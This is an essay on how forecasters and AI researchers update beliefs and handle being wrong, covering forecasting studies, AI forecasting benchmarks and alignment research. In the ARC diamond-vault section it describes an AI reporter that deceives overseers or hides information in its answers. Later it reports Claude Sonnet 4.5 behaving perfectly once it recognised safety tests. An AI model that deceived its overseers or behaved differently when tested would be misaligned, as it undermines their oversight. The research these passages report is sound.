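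Her update frequency is three, because the researchers counted her first forecast and her two changes but not the repeat. The changes were a rise of 20 percentage points and a fall of 36, so their average size is 28 points. One of her four entries repeated the one before, so her rate of re-entering old forecasts is 25%.

Comparing habits with accuracy on the same questions could mislead, because a dramatic question may prompt large revisions and also be hard to forecast. The researchers therefore split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times. People's habits were stable across the two halves, with a correlation of 0.98 for update frequency and 0.79 for the size of changes.

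The table shows the statistical model's predicted Brier scores for an untrained forecaster who is one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the other two. The predicted score for an untrained forecaster who is average on all three is 0.36.

| Habit | Low value | Predicted Brier score | High value | Predicted Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
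| Average size of a change | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that repeat the old forecast | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The most accurate forecasters made many small changes. Re-entering an old forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy, even though it meant returning to the website and considering the question again. This link was weaker than the links for the frequency and size of changes, and it disappeared in some of the researchers' further checks.

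After their promotion, superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the core sample, and changed their forecasts by 11 points on average instead of 20. They also had training and teammates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their updating habits. Among the 175 superforecasters, those who made smaller changes were still more accurate, but the link between update frequency and accuracy was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

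People who made frequent, small updates to their forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.29, against 0.43 for those who made rare, large ones. Of this 0.14 gap, 0.02 comes from calibration and 0.12 from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The researcher with the 80% idea improved her expected score in the same way.

### Why making smaller changes would not help

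Atanasov and his colleagues warn against concluding that forecasters should change their minds in smaller steps, for reasons shown in two of their analyses.

One analysis compared each person's first forecast on a question with their last. Forecasters who made small changes had more accurate first forecasts. People who updated often had first forecasts no better than anyone else's, but update frequency best predicted the accuracy of the last forecast. So small changes are mostly a sign that someone started close to the right answer, while frequent updating goes with improvement.

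In the other, they recalculated people's forecasts as if every change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. The Assad forecaster would have gone from 25% to 51% and then to 4% with changes 30% larger, and from 25% to 39% and then to 14% with changes 30% smaller. Shrinking everyone's changes made the final forecasts up to 4% less accurate. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved accuracy by only about 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones. Even forecasters who already made small changes would have gained a little from making larger ones.

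The link between frequent updating and improvement is also hard to interpret, because people who updated often differed in other ways too. They logged in more, followed more links to news stories, knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of actively open-minded thinking. People who made small changes to their forecasts were not especially hardworking, but they did better on tests of reasoning. Atanasov's Scientific American article *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* compares the frequent updaters to Aesop's tortoise and those who made small changes to the hare.

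In a fuller model that added psychological test scores for 382 of the forecasters, reasoning ability still predicted accuracy, but open-mindedness did not. Open-mindedness may still help by making people revise more often, because the model controlled for how often people updated and would hide that benefit. But these data give no sign of a benefit beyond updating habits.

Small updates also suit some questions better than others. Of the questions for which the researchers could define a status quo, 77% ended without a change, and most news about them was weak evidence. The researchers note that large revisions may be more appropriate in sport or clinical drug trials, where a single event can settle much of the question. A single laboratory experiment can do the same. The researcher whose good test failed was right to move her estimate 47 points at once, and moving it five points at a time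 would have made her less accurate.

The forecasters may still have an easier time emotionally than she does. Atanasov and his colleagues suggest that the best forecasters experience their task as "a long sequence of slight surprises". That is a guess, but if it is right, forecasters who revise every week will seldom have to admit a large error. They would then have less to fear from each revision and may need less help from techniques for making correction pleasant.

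### What an hour of training changed

The link between updating habits and accuracy is only a correlation, because nobody assigned people to update often or rarely. For training, though, the researchers ran an experiment. At the start of each season, they randomly assigned about half the participants to a course that took about an hour. It improved accuracy by about 8% to 10% in each of the four seasons. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) puts the improvement in Brier scores at 6% to 11%, from training that took less than an hour. Mellers (2014) reports that training, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

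Three of the course's lessons were relevant to updating. Forecasters learned to start with a base rate, how often similar events have happened in the past. For example, someone forecasting a US presidential election can count how often the candidate who led in mid-October won. Forecasters also learned to combine conflicting sources. According to Scientific American, a person who sees one poll with her favourite ahead and another with her favourite behind will usually believe the first and dismiss the second, but would do better to average them. The third lesson was how to revise a forecast when new information arrives, though the course did not tell people to make small changes or to enjoy being wrong.

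Trained forecasters changed their forecasts by 19 points on average, compared with 22 for the others. They also updated about 15% more often, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that smaller changes accounted for 29% of the benefit of training and more frequent changes for 17%, though the 17% figure is also uncertain.

Random assignment supports the claim that training made people more accurate and their changes smaller, but not that the smaller changes caused the gain in accuracy. Training may instead have improved people's first forecasts by teaching them to use base rates, and someone who starts closer to the truth will both score better and need smaller corrections. The simulation favours this explanation, since shrinking people's changes without improving their first forecasts made their forecasts less accurate.

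The benefit may also be somewhat overstated. Forecasters assigned to training had to complete it before taking part, so some less motivated people may have dropped out of that group but not the other. Still, an hour's instruction in how to weigh evidence has much stronger support than any of the techniques for making correction enjoyable, because the researchers compared thousands of scored forecasts from randomly assigned people.

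### Testing for too many changes of mind

Someone who updates often might be overreacting to every headline. This will eventually worsen her Brier scores, but it can also be tested from her changes in credence alone, without knowing what she ought to have believed. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, describes the test. It builds on the rule that, with correct updating, squared changes in credence match the fall in uncertainty on average.

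To see why, suppose a credence moves from p to q. The squared change is (q − p)² and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(2p − 1)(p − q).

If a person updates correctly, her next credence will on average equal her present one, so the expected values of p − q and of the whole expression are zero. In the long run, her squared changes must therefore add up to the fall in her uncertainty. If they add up to more, her credences have tended to move back towards 50%.

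No uncertainty remains once a question has an answer, so her squared changes over the whole life of the question, including the last step to 0% or 100%, should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is now her first forecast. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance of two heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 3/16. Half the time the first toss is tails, and she drops to 0%, a squared change of 1/16. Otherwise she rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, and her squared changes add up to 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16.

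The Assad forecaster also started at 25%, so her total should average 0.188. Her moves to 45%, to 9% and, since Assad was still president on the deadline, to 0% add up to

0.20² + 0.36² + 0.09² = 0.178.

That is close, but one question is almost no evidence. If Assad had fallen just before the deadline, her last step would have been from 9% to 100% and her total about 1.0, more than five times the expected figure. That would not have made her irrational, because events with a 9% chance sometimes happen. In the coin example, even a perfectly rational person never gets the average total on a single occasion.

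A total from one question is strong evidence of a mistake only if it is extremely large. If a forecaster starts at 50% and updates correctly, her expected total is 0.25. Because the total is never negative, it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 5, which is twenty times the expected value. A total above 5 is therefore good evidence of a mistake, but she would need more than 125 swings of 20 points to get there. A very small total on one question can never show that she is too stubborn.

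The test becomes useful when there are many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 Good Judgment Project forecasters and 291 events, and found about 20% more movement than there should have been. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat the pattern in the second half. Atanasov and colleagues ran the same comparison and found that forecasters who made small changes came close to the correct amount of movement, while those who made large changes moved far too much. Frequent updaters had less excess movement than infrequent ones, so on the whole they were not overreacting to news.

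Excess movement doesn't have to come from overreacting to news. Suppose someone gives 95% to events that happen 80% of the time and never revises until she learns the answer. Her initial uncertainty is only 0.0475, but her expected movement is

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825,

nearly four times as much. She fails the test although she never changed her mind before the end. This may be one reason why the simulation found that many people's changes were slightly too small while the movement test found too much movement. A forecaster can begin with too much confidence, wander back and forth, and still not go far enough in the right direction by her last forecast.

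### Changes in a predictable direction

Forecasts on public websites often drift steadily one way. This doesn't prove that the forecasters are slow, though some observers argue that a forecaster who can see where her credence is heading should move it there now. The direction of her next change can be quite predictable when a likely small change one way is balanced by an unlikely large change the other way. The researcher with the 80% idea could rightly expect her test to raise her credence for the same reason.

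Questions with a deadline are the clearest example of why forecasts need frequent updating. Suppose a forecaster thinks a government has a 5% chance of falling in any month it is still standing. The chance that it will fall within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If nothing happens, she should lower her forecast as time runs out.

| Months passed without the government falling | Chance that it falls before the year ends |
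|---|---|
| 0 | 46% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 9 | 14% |
| 12 | 0% |

In the first month she has a 95% chance of dropping about 3 points and a 5% chance of rising 54 points. The expected drop and rise cancel out, so she has no reason to lower her forecast today, even though she will almost certainly lower it by the end of the month. If she went straight to 0% to save time, she would be wrong in 46 cases out of 100.

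Her movement also looks strangely small in a quiet year. The squares of her monthly steps add up to only 0.018, while her initial uncertainty was 0.248. Years in which the government falls raise the average, because their totals average about 0.52. A small total on one question therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is stubborn.

Even without a deadline, a credence can be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election probably has more evidence for the candidate than against, and should expect the next piece of news to be favourable more often than not. Her estimate might have a 75% chance of rising to 65% and a 25% chance of falling to 45%, so its expected value is still 60%. Favourable news should still raise her estimate, because she could not be sure of getting it.

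Some forecasters do update too slowly, but it takes a long record to show it. If events whose probability a forecaster has raised from 60% to 70% happen 85% of the time, she should have raised it further. A steady rise in a single forecast can't show that she updated too slowly, because correct updates can also produce a steady rise.

For the same reason, other people gradually coming round to one's view is poor evidence of superior judgement. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 80% to each of a set of claims and one person gives 95% to all of them. On about four claims in five, the crowd's estimate will rise past hers, and she will feel that she saw it coming. But her expected Brier score is 0.365, which is worse than the crowd's 0.32, because she was overconfident about the claims that turn out false. She may prefer not to count those.

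### How AI forecasters update

Researchers now run similar tests on AI models, which can answer the same question many times. The models make some of the same mistakes as people, even though they have no careers to protect.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 330 questions about events from late December 2025 to March 2026 while replaying the news from that period one day at a time. The agents could search past articles, revise their forecasts and see the answers to questions that had closed. In early runs, models from DeepSeek and Qwen made forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the remaining days without revising them, so the researchers added prompts encouraging updates.

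Every model's forecasts became more accurate during the simulation. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did best, and its favoured answer was right on 25% of the questions, which were not multiple-choice. DeepSeek V4 Pro revised almost every forecast and improved a great deal from a weak start, while GLM 5.1 updated least and did poorly. Frequent updating also goes with improvement in people, though with so few models the match is only suggestive. GPT 5.5 moved in the same direction as the betting site Polymarket but later on a question about Nepal's next prime minister, and it reached the same view before the bettors did on the Super Bowl.

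The agents sometimes became overconfident because they treated explanations and lessons in their own earlier notes as established facts. A human forecaster who keeps a diary of her reasons runs the same risk if she rereads it for support instead of checking whether the reasons still hold.

One way to update badly is to move too little on new evidence. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) showed small open models a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, then a news headline, and compared how the models' forecasts changed with how the human crowd's did. Across 1,613 pairs of questions and headlines, the models' forecasts moved much less than the crowd's, and the best model matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or none) only about 35% of the time. Asking for a direction instead of a probability raised the best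 score to 49%. Adding all the earlier news mostly made the larger models worse.

Some of the sluggishness may come from the method, because the models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, a scale too coarse to show a change of three percentage points. A second measure, based on the probabilities inside the models, gave similar results. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models that people now use for forecasting.

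The other way is to become more certain without new evidence. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's first credence predicts how that credence changes as the model reasons. If someone updates correctly, the average change is zero whatever her first credence was, even if the direction of her next change is predictable. The researchers plotted changes against first credences and measured the slope. A positive slope means that claims the model first thought likely came to seem more likely, and unlikely ones less likely.

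When models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. On forecasting questions it averaged 0.037, so a model starting at 80% moved about two points further upward at each step than one starting at 20%. On opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, the slope averaged 0.103. Models told to think critically had almost the same average slope as models given no instructions, much as students told to be unbiased were as biased as the rest.

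On forecasting questions, the combinations with steeper slopes also had worse Brier scores. This suggests that the models' reasoning made them more confident than was justified, whereas a positive slope alone could mean that their first credences were too cautious. The researchers tested GPT-4o and other models of its generation, but not newer ones.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a practice that a person could copy. After each web search, his forecasting agent had to write down its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. He measured accuracy on an index from 0 to 100, where always answering 50% scores 50. On 400 questions, keeping this record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 70.3 to 72.3. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.4, and Murphy doesn't know why.

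One of his examples shows how misleading a single record of changes can be. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. In one of five attempts, the agent started at 50%, dropped to 5% because such renamings usually fail, and jumped to 65% when it learned of the order and that Google had changed its maps. It stayed there through several fruitless searches, then fell to 28% when it concluded that WorldAtlas used fixed images that someone would have to redraw. The site did not make the change in time. The squared changes in the agent's forecast add up to 0.78, three times the 0.25 expected from a start at 50%. Yet this was the best of the five attempts, whose average forecast was 57%.

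Murphy also tested a more formal way of updating. He asked a model to rate how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, then combined the ratings using the rules of probability. The best version scored 65.7 on the 80 questions he used for this comparison, while asking the model directly for a revised probability scored 70.4. The formal method did best when it counted each result at about a third of its apparent strength. One likely reason is that search results overlap. Five articles about the same presidential order are close to a single piece of evidence, so a forecaster who raises her estimate after each one is counting the same news five times.

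## How alignment researchers have handled being wrong

Murphy's forecasting agent found out within a few months whether WorldAtlas would change its maps, but alignment researchers often make claims that nobody can check for years, such as that a training method will keep an AI system honest once it is far more capable than the people overseeing it. Tests on today's systems may not settle such claims. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) that a method that works on AI of human ability could fail soon afterwards, and that researchers might get no clear warning until the danger was close.

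The community is also small. Many of its members know one another and read the same online forums, so someone who criticizes a well-known idea may be criticizing the work of a friend or future employer. The small size also makes it easy for people who disagree to find each other and make a bet.

Most of what outsiders know about how alignment researchers react to refutation comes from accounts the researchers chose to publish. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers welcome correction and publish half of their large errors, while the other 80 publish 5% of theirs. If each makes one large error, readers will see 14 accounts, 10 of them by people who welcome correction, and may conclude that the attitude is common. Nobody has followed similar researchers who took refutation badly to find out whether they were wrong more often, so published cases can show how people changed their minds but not whether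 doing it well made them more accurate.

### Turner's lost bet

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Alex Turner describes writing to protect himself rather than to find the truth. He began the PhD insecure about his credentials, so he set out to earn respect first. He worried about upvotes and winning arguments, and feared that someone would refute a post he had not written carefully enough. When a high-status researcher wrote something confusing, he assumed that he had misread it.

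He noticed how this was hurting his thinking in 2022, when a fellow researcher, Quintin Pope, brought him a new theory of alignment. It began by asking why neuroscientists don't rewire their own brains for constant pleasure. After a few days Turner suspected that Pope was broadly right, but realised he had been stopping himself from thinking so because it didn't seem sceptical enough. He could see that he would keep becoming more optimistic, so he raised his credence at once.

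Turner came to think there was about a 5% chance that the theory was a fairly short path to solving alignment. He decided to publicise it because a solution would be so valuable, although he expected to look a little silly. Previously he would have waited until he understood every part, which he now calls "cowardice and social anxiety, dressed up as prudence and skepticism".

Turner also thinks he chose comfortable problems. He had spent thousands of hours proving theorems about how AI systems behave if they are very good at getting reward, the score that guides their training. He later concluded that reward mostly determines how much a system learns from each example, so a trained system need not be trying to get it. He found this error by reasoning, not experiment. When he wrote that he should have stopped his work on power-seeking AI much earlier, a commenter replied that the work might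 still help people build safer systems and was useful for convincing machine learning researchers that alignment is hard. They had no agreed test, so they could not settle whether Turner had made a mistake.

His next large error was a testable claim about steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to push its answers in some direction, such as making them friendlier. Turner thought that models had learned a truthful way of answering that was not always strongly active, and that a suitable vector could strengthen it. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, was sceptical, and the two made a bet.

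At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vector raised the score by about 16 points, while putting the same 256 questions and answers into the prompt raised it by only 4. After Google updated the model, the vector raised the score from 75% to 92.6%, but the long prompt raised it to 95%. The difference is about six answers out of 256, so it is weak evidence that prompting is better. But prompting is the obvious thing to try first, and Turner had hoped steering would clearly beat it.

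Another encouraging result came from an error in the data. On a test of whether the model could spot invented answers, a vector seemed to raise the score from 25% to 56%. The team found that the labels were reversed, so right answers counted as wrong. If each question had two options, the vector had actually lowered the score from 75% to 44%, and the team should have been suspicious of a starting score of 25%, since guessing would give about 50%. The team had checked by hand whether the "correct" answers made sense, but not consistently. They now advise inspecting a representative sample of every dataset.

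As the bad results came in, Turner noticed himself starting to rationalise. He asked himself what hurt most, and it was losing the bet. So he made himself say aloud that he had been wrong to be excited about this line of research and that Greenblatt had been more right. After that, he recalls, everything was easier, because he had already admitted what he was afraid to admit. This is close to the exercise of saying "I was wrong" out loud, except that he did it without a friend and felt relief rather than pleasure.

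Turner treats the result as only slight evidence against his wider theory of how models work, and still thinks steering is useful for narrower purposes. That is a reasonable update after one kind of test on one family of models. He has also found that explaining an error can expose another. Before the 2024 US presidential election, he had come to put the chance of a Democratic win at 80%, partly because turnout was high and he believed that high turnout favoured Democrats. While writing about his mistake, he looked for a source for that belief and found that turnout and Democratic success were hardly related.

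### Building and breaking proposals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, tried to get refutations without waiting for more powerful AI. In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But the plan might involve swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the video accurately, the system must contain some information about the swap or the tampering. The problem is to train another component, called the reporter, to answer questions truthfully from that information. ARC calls this eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

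Researchers work on the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method for training the reporter. The breaker describes a possible situation in which this method would produce a reporter that gives plainly false answers. The builder can argue that the situation is implausible or contradictory. If that fails, the builder proposes another method, and the game continues until they have a method nobody can break or a situation that defeats every method.

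The breaker usually relies on a reporter that answers with what a person watching the video would believe. In training, where people know what happened, its answers match an honest reporter's. They differ only when the camera fools people, which is when honesty matters. The table shows several rounds of the game, the last two from a contest that ARC held in 2022.

| Proposal | How it could fail |
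|---|---|
| Train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence | The reporter learns to predict what people would believe |
| Have a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened | The reporter learns to look for every trick a person could think of, but misses tricks beyond human understanding |
| Use AI assistants to extend human understanding | The guarding system may learn things that people and their assistants could discover only at much greater cost |
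| Reward the reporter if another AI system finds its answers useful | The reporter hides information in arbitrary details of its answers |
| Require similar answers when the guarding system's internal state changes only slightly | A tiny internal change, such as adding "not" to a sentence, could stand for a large change in the world |

A single situation, however unlikely, is enough to rule out a proposal. Christiano and his co-authors want methods that work however far AI develops, and they find simple imaginary cases quicker to study than messy real ones. But the breaker refutes only the claim that a method always works. A researcher who loses a round should have almost no confidence in that claim, and can still think the method would quite likely work in practice.

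The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest that offered outsiders between $5,000 and $50,000 for a proposal. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry that survived all the counterexamples already on the list could win even if ARC then refuted it with a new one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000, but nobody won the top prize. In *ELK prize results*, the organisers say the number and quality of the entries surprised them. They were also wrong to expect more variety, since most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. They describe each main family of ideas with the counterexample that defeats it, and admit that they made many fuzzy judgements and no doubt plenty of mistakes.

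Their forecast for their own research is harder to judge. In December 2021, Christiano and his co-authors were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress on solving the problem, or at least on understanding what makes it difficult. They did not define significant progress, so almost any outcome could fit the forecast. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* later described most of the approaches in the 2021 report as alternatives "that we are no longer pursuing". The group had moved on to looking for explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, which it hopes to use to detect misalignment.

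In 2025 a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that its theoretical work was advancing faster than at any time since 2022. ARC also directed readers to a series of posts by a former member, David Matolcsi, on the obstacles its plans face. Pointing readers to a critic is a good sign, but ARC remains the main judge of its own progress. Researchers playing the game learn quickly about individual proposals but only slowly about whether the whole approach is worthwhile.

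### Productive mistakes

Some researchers think a field in this position should worry less about being wrong. Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, writes that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal but thinks the field is making progress. He disagrees with how ARC states its problem and with each solution it considers, but values the resulting discussion.

Shimi takes the phrase from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction. The two men formulated a conjecture that Andrew Wiles later used to prove Fermat's last theorem. Shimi also points out that Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun at first predicted observations less accurately than the theory it replaced. He recommends asking how an unpromising idea might lead to something good, as well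 as looking for its flaws. He also wants researchers to take different approaches, because each one eventually stops producing new evidence.

Shimi picks his examples from history, where he already knows which mistakes proved useful. He expects most strange new ideas to be worthless, so a researcher cannot use the examples to decide which of her own ideas to keep. Shimura tried to imitate Taniyama and found it "quite difficult to make good mistakes", which suggests that people cannot acquire this skill just by deciding to.

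His argument is stronger as advice about which ideas to work on than about which to believe. Turner could promote Pope's theory while giving it only a 5% chance of being right. A precise idea is also more worth working on than an equally unlikely vague one, because its mistakes are easier to find and learn from.

Finding mistakes in other people's ideas can make researchers overconfident in their own. In *"Other people are wrong" vs "I am right"* (2019), Buck Shlegeris writes that he used to move too quickly from thinking others were wrong to thinking he was right. In the early 2010s he thought the common arguments against worrying about AI were stupid, and he still thought so in 2019. But his own view had been badly oversimplified. He had imagined that someone would build a single AI system that improved itself until it could control the world, and he had not considered slower or less dramatic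 paths. He concluded that he was much better at finding holes in other people's arguments than in his own.

Suppose a researcher considers four accounts of how AI will develop, her own among them, and gives each a 25% probability. If she completely refutes one of the others, the probability of her own rises only to 33%. She is still twice as likely to be wrong as right, though winning the argument may feel like settling the question.

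Shlegeris also describes overreacting to criticism. After someone criticised his manner and his approach to work with unexpected harshness, he at first moved a long way towards the critic's view, then moved 70% of the way back after ten more hours of thinking and talking to people. A colleague, Claire Zabel, thought he was too quick to accept new stories that sounded true and to expect others to either refute his stories on the spot or accept them.

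### DeepMind's test of its own tool

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each item would match a concept people could recognise, such as deception. They judged an autoencoder mainly by how accurately it could rebuild the original activations from a few readable items. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, doubts he learned much in the first half of 2024.

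Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether autoencoders were useful for a practical task. They reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help people understand whether a model was deceiving them, the tool should already let people do something they could not do before. The task was to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. The team trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous question.

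The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property directly from the activations. The team expected a detector that used only a few meaningful concepts to work better on new jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to pick up coincidences in the training examples. Instead, linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Detectors that used a single dictionary item could not fit the training examples, and those that used about 20 did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones.

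The disappointed team suspected that their autoencoders did poorly because the training data was general text rather than conversations. Training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap with linear probes. The team also reported that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, which had helped them notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. They removed these differences, which might otherwise have misled the probes.

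The team gave fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. It also drew on failures that other groups had reported on related tasks. One of these reports, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), found that adding autoencoders to simpler methods did not consistently improve results. A calculation with invented numbers shows why several modest failures can justify a large change. Suppose a team is 80% confident that a tool will transform its field. Suppose also that a transformative tool would fail half of tests like this one, while an ordinary tool would fail 80%. One failure should lower the team's confidence to 71%, and four independent failures should lower it to 38%.

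Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with the team about what the experiment had refuted. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe on this task, so the result was evidence about the limits of interpretability in general. According to the exchange that Marks reposted, a member of the team answered that the result was one reason among several, and a "more emotionally salient one". Marks kept his objection but agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate map of a model's concepts "probably do have a big update to make".

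Later evidence has mostly supported the team. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features. They still explained about 71% of the variation in the data, so researchers who checked only how well the autoencoders rebuilt the data would have thought the autoencoders were working.

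*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is more precise about where autoencoders help. They are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but simple methods are better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. One such method, the steering vector, disappointed Turner on truthfulness but proved valuable for something else. Anthropic used one to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 act as though nobody was testing it, after the model had recognised the company's safety tests and behaved perfectly in them.

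Nanda says it is "really, really easy to fool yourself" in research. His team now lets people follow their curiosity for about two weeks, then requires them to find an objective task to check whether they have learned anything true and useful. This limits how long an attractive idea can go untested, but the team could lose a good idea that needs three months.

### Developers who felt faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studies how much AI speeds up programming because this affects how quickly AI companies can improve their models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial with 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers chose at random whether the developer could use AI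 tools. The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 37 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 37 |
| Developers' forecast | 46 |
| Developers' impression afterwards | 48 |
| Measured result | 71 |

The measured slowdown was 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers could usually predict which tasks would take longer, but they thought AI sped them up, and weeks of using the tools barely changed their minds. They never did the same task both with and without AI, so they got no direct feedback on the difference from their daily work. One participant recalled that getting an AI agent to do repetitive work was more fun, like a game, although he did not think it was faster.

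Becker and his colleagues did not expect the slowdown either, and examined 21 possible explanations for it. They found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the unreliability of the AI tools, and evidence against six. The other ten were unclear. They warned that the result did not apply to all programming and that better AI could reverse it.

The follow-up began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR called its data unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks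 they didn't want to do without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

The developers' beliefs now determined what evidence they produced, as in Zollman's model of a field that stops testing a treatment. A developer who is sure that AI helps her will not submit the tasks where she expects it to help most. The trial then underestimates the benefit if she is right, and she never finds out if she is wrong. METR plans to try shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks.

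People who know about the 2025 result may now judge themselves differently. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group studied, and the organisation suggests that they had the earlier gap between perceived and actual benefit in mind. This could make their answers more accurate, or they could be overcorrecting if the gap is smaller with today's much better tools than it was in early 2025. We can't tell which from the survey, because it did not measure anyone's output.

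### Moving the date

AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, often concern dates many years away. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, one of Christiano's co-authors on the diamond problem, estimated an even chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by about 2050. In 2022 she moved the date to about 2040. Early in 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year AI agents would manage half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 24 hours. Within two months, after a new model had already got about halfway there, she wrote that she had underestimated AI again and now expected the figure to be more than 100 hours.

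Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues have revised their AI forecasts in both directions. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027. In December 2025, they published a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than their previous model had. They now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In spring 2026, they moved their estimates more than a year earlier because AI agents had improved faster than they expected.

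A forecaster can change her predicted date for an AI milestone without having been wrong. Suppose she thinks the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already. The date by which it has an even chance of arriving is then always about six and a half years away. At the start of 2025 she would say mid-2031, and a year later, if it hadn't arrived, she would say mid-2032. Her date should move even though she has learned nothing new about how AI develops. If it moves by more than the time that has passed, or moves earlier, that is better evidence that she has changed her mind.

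Repeated surprises in the same direction can be a sign of bias. Cotra's two revisions both went towards faster progress, so she had reason to suspect that her method was too cautious and to move further than the latest model alone would justify. Kokotajlo's group moved its forecast later and then earlier, as one would expect from forecasters without a lasting bias, but also from people who overreact to recent news. Two revisions are too few to tell which. Cotra could discover her error within weeks because she had forecast a measurable quantity for the end of the same year, but nobody can score her date for transformative AI yet.

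### Letting outsiders look

An outside reviewer can look for errors that an organisation has missed or would rather not publish. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to evidence the public could not see, and METR reviewed that part of the report and published its conclusions in October.

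METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A person can agree with a conclusion and still learn a lot from a refutation of the reasons for it. Risk that is low because the safeguards are good may stay low as the models improve, but risk that is low because the models can't do much damage will rise with their abilities. METR's criticism therefore gives readers little reason to change their view of the models of July 2026, but a good reason to be less confident about their successors.

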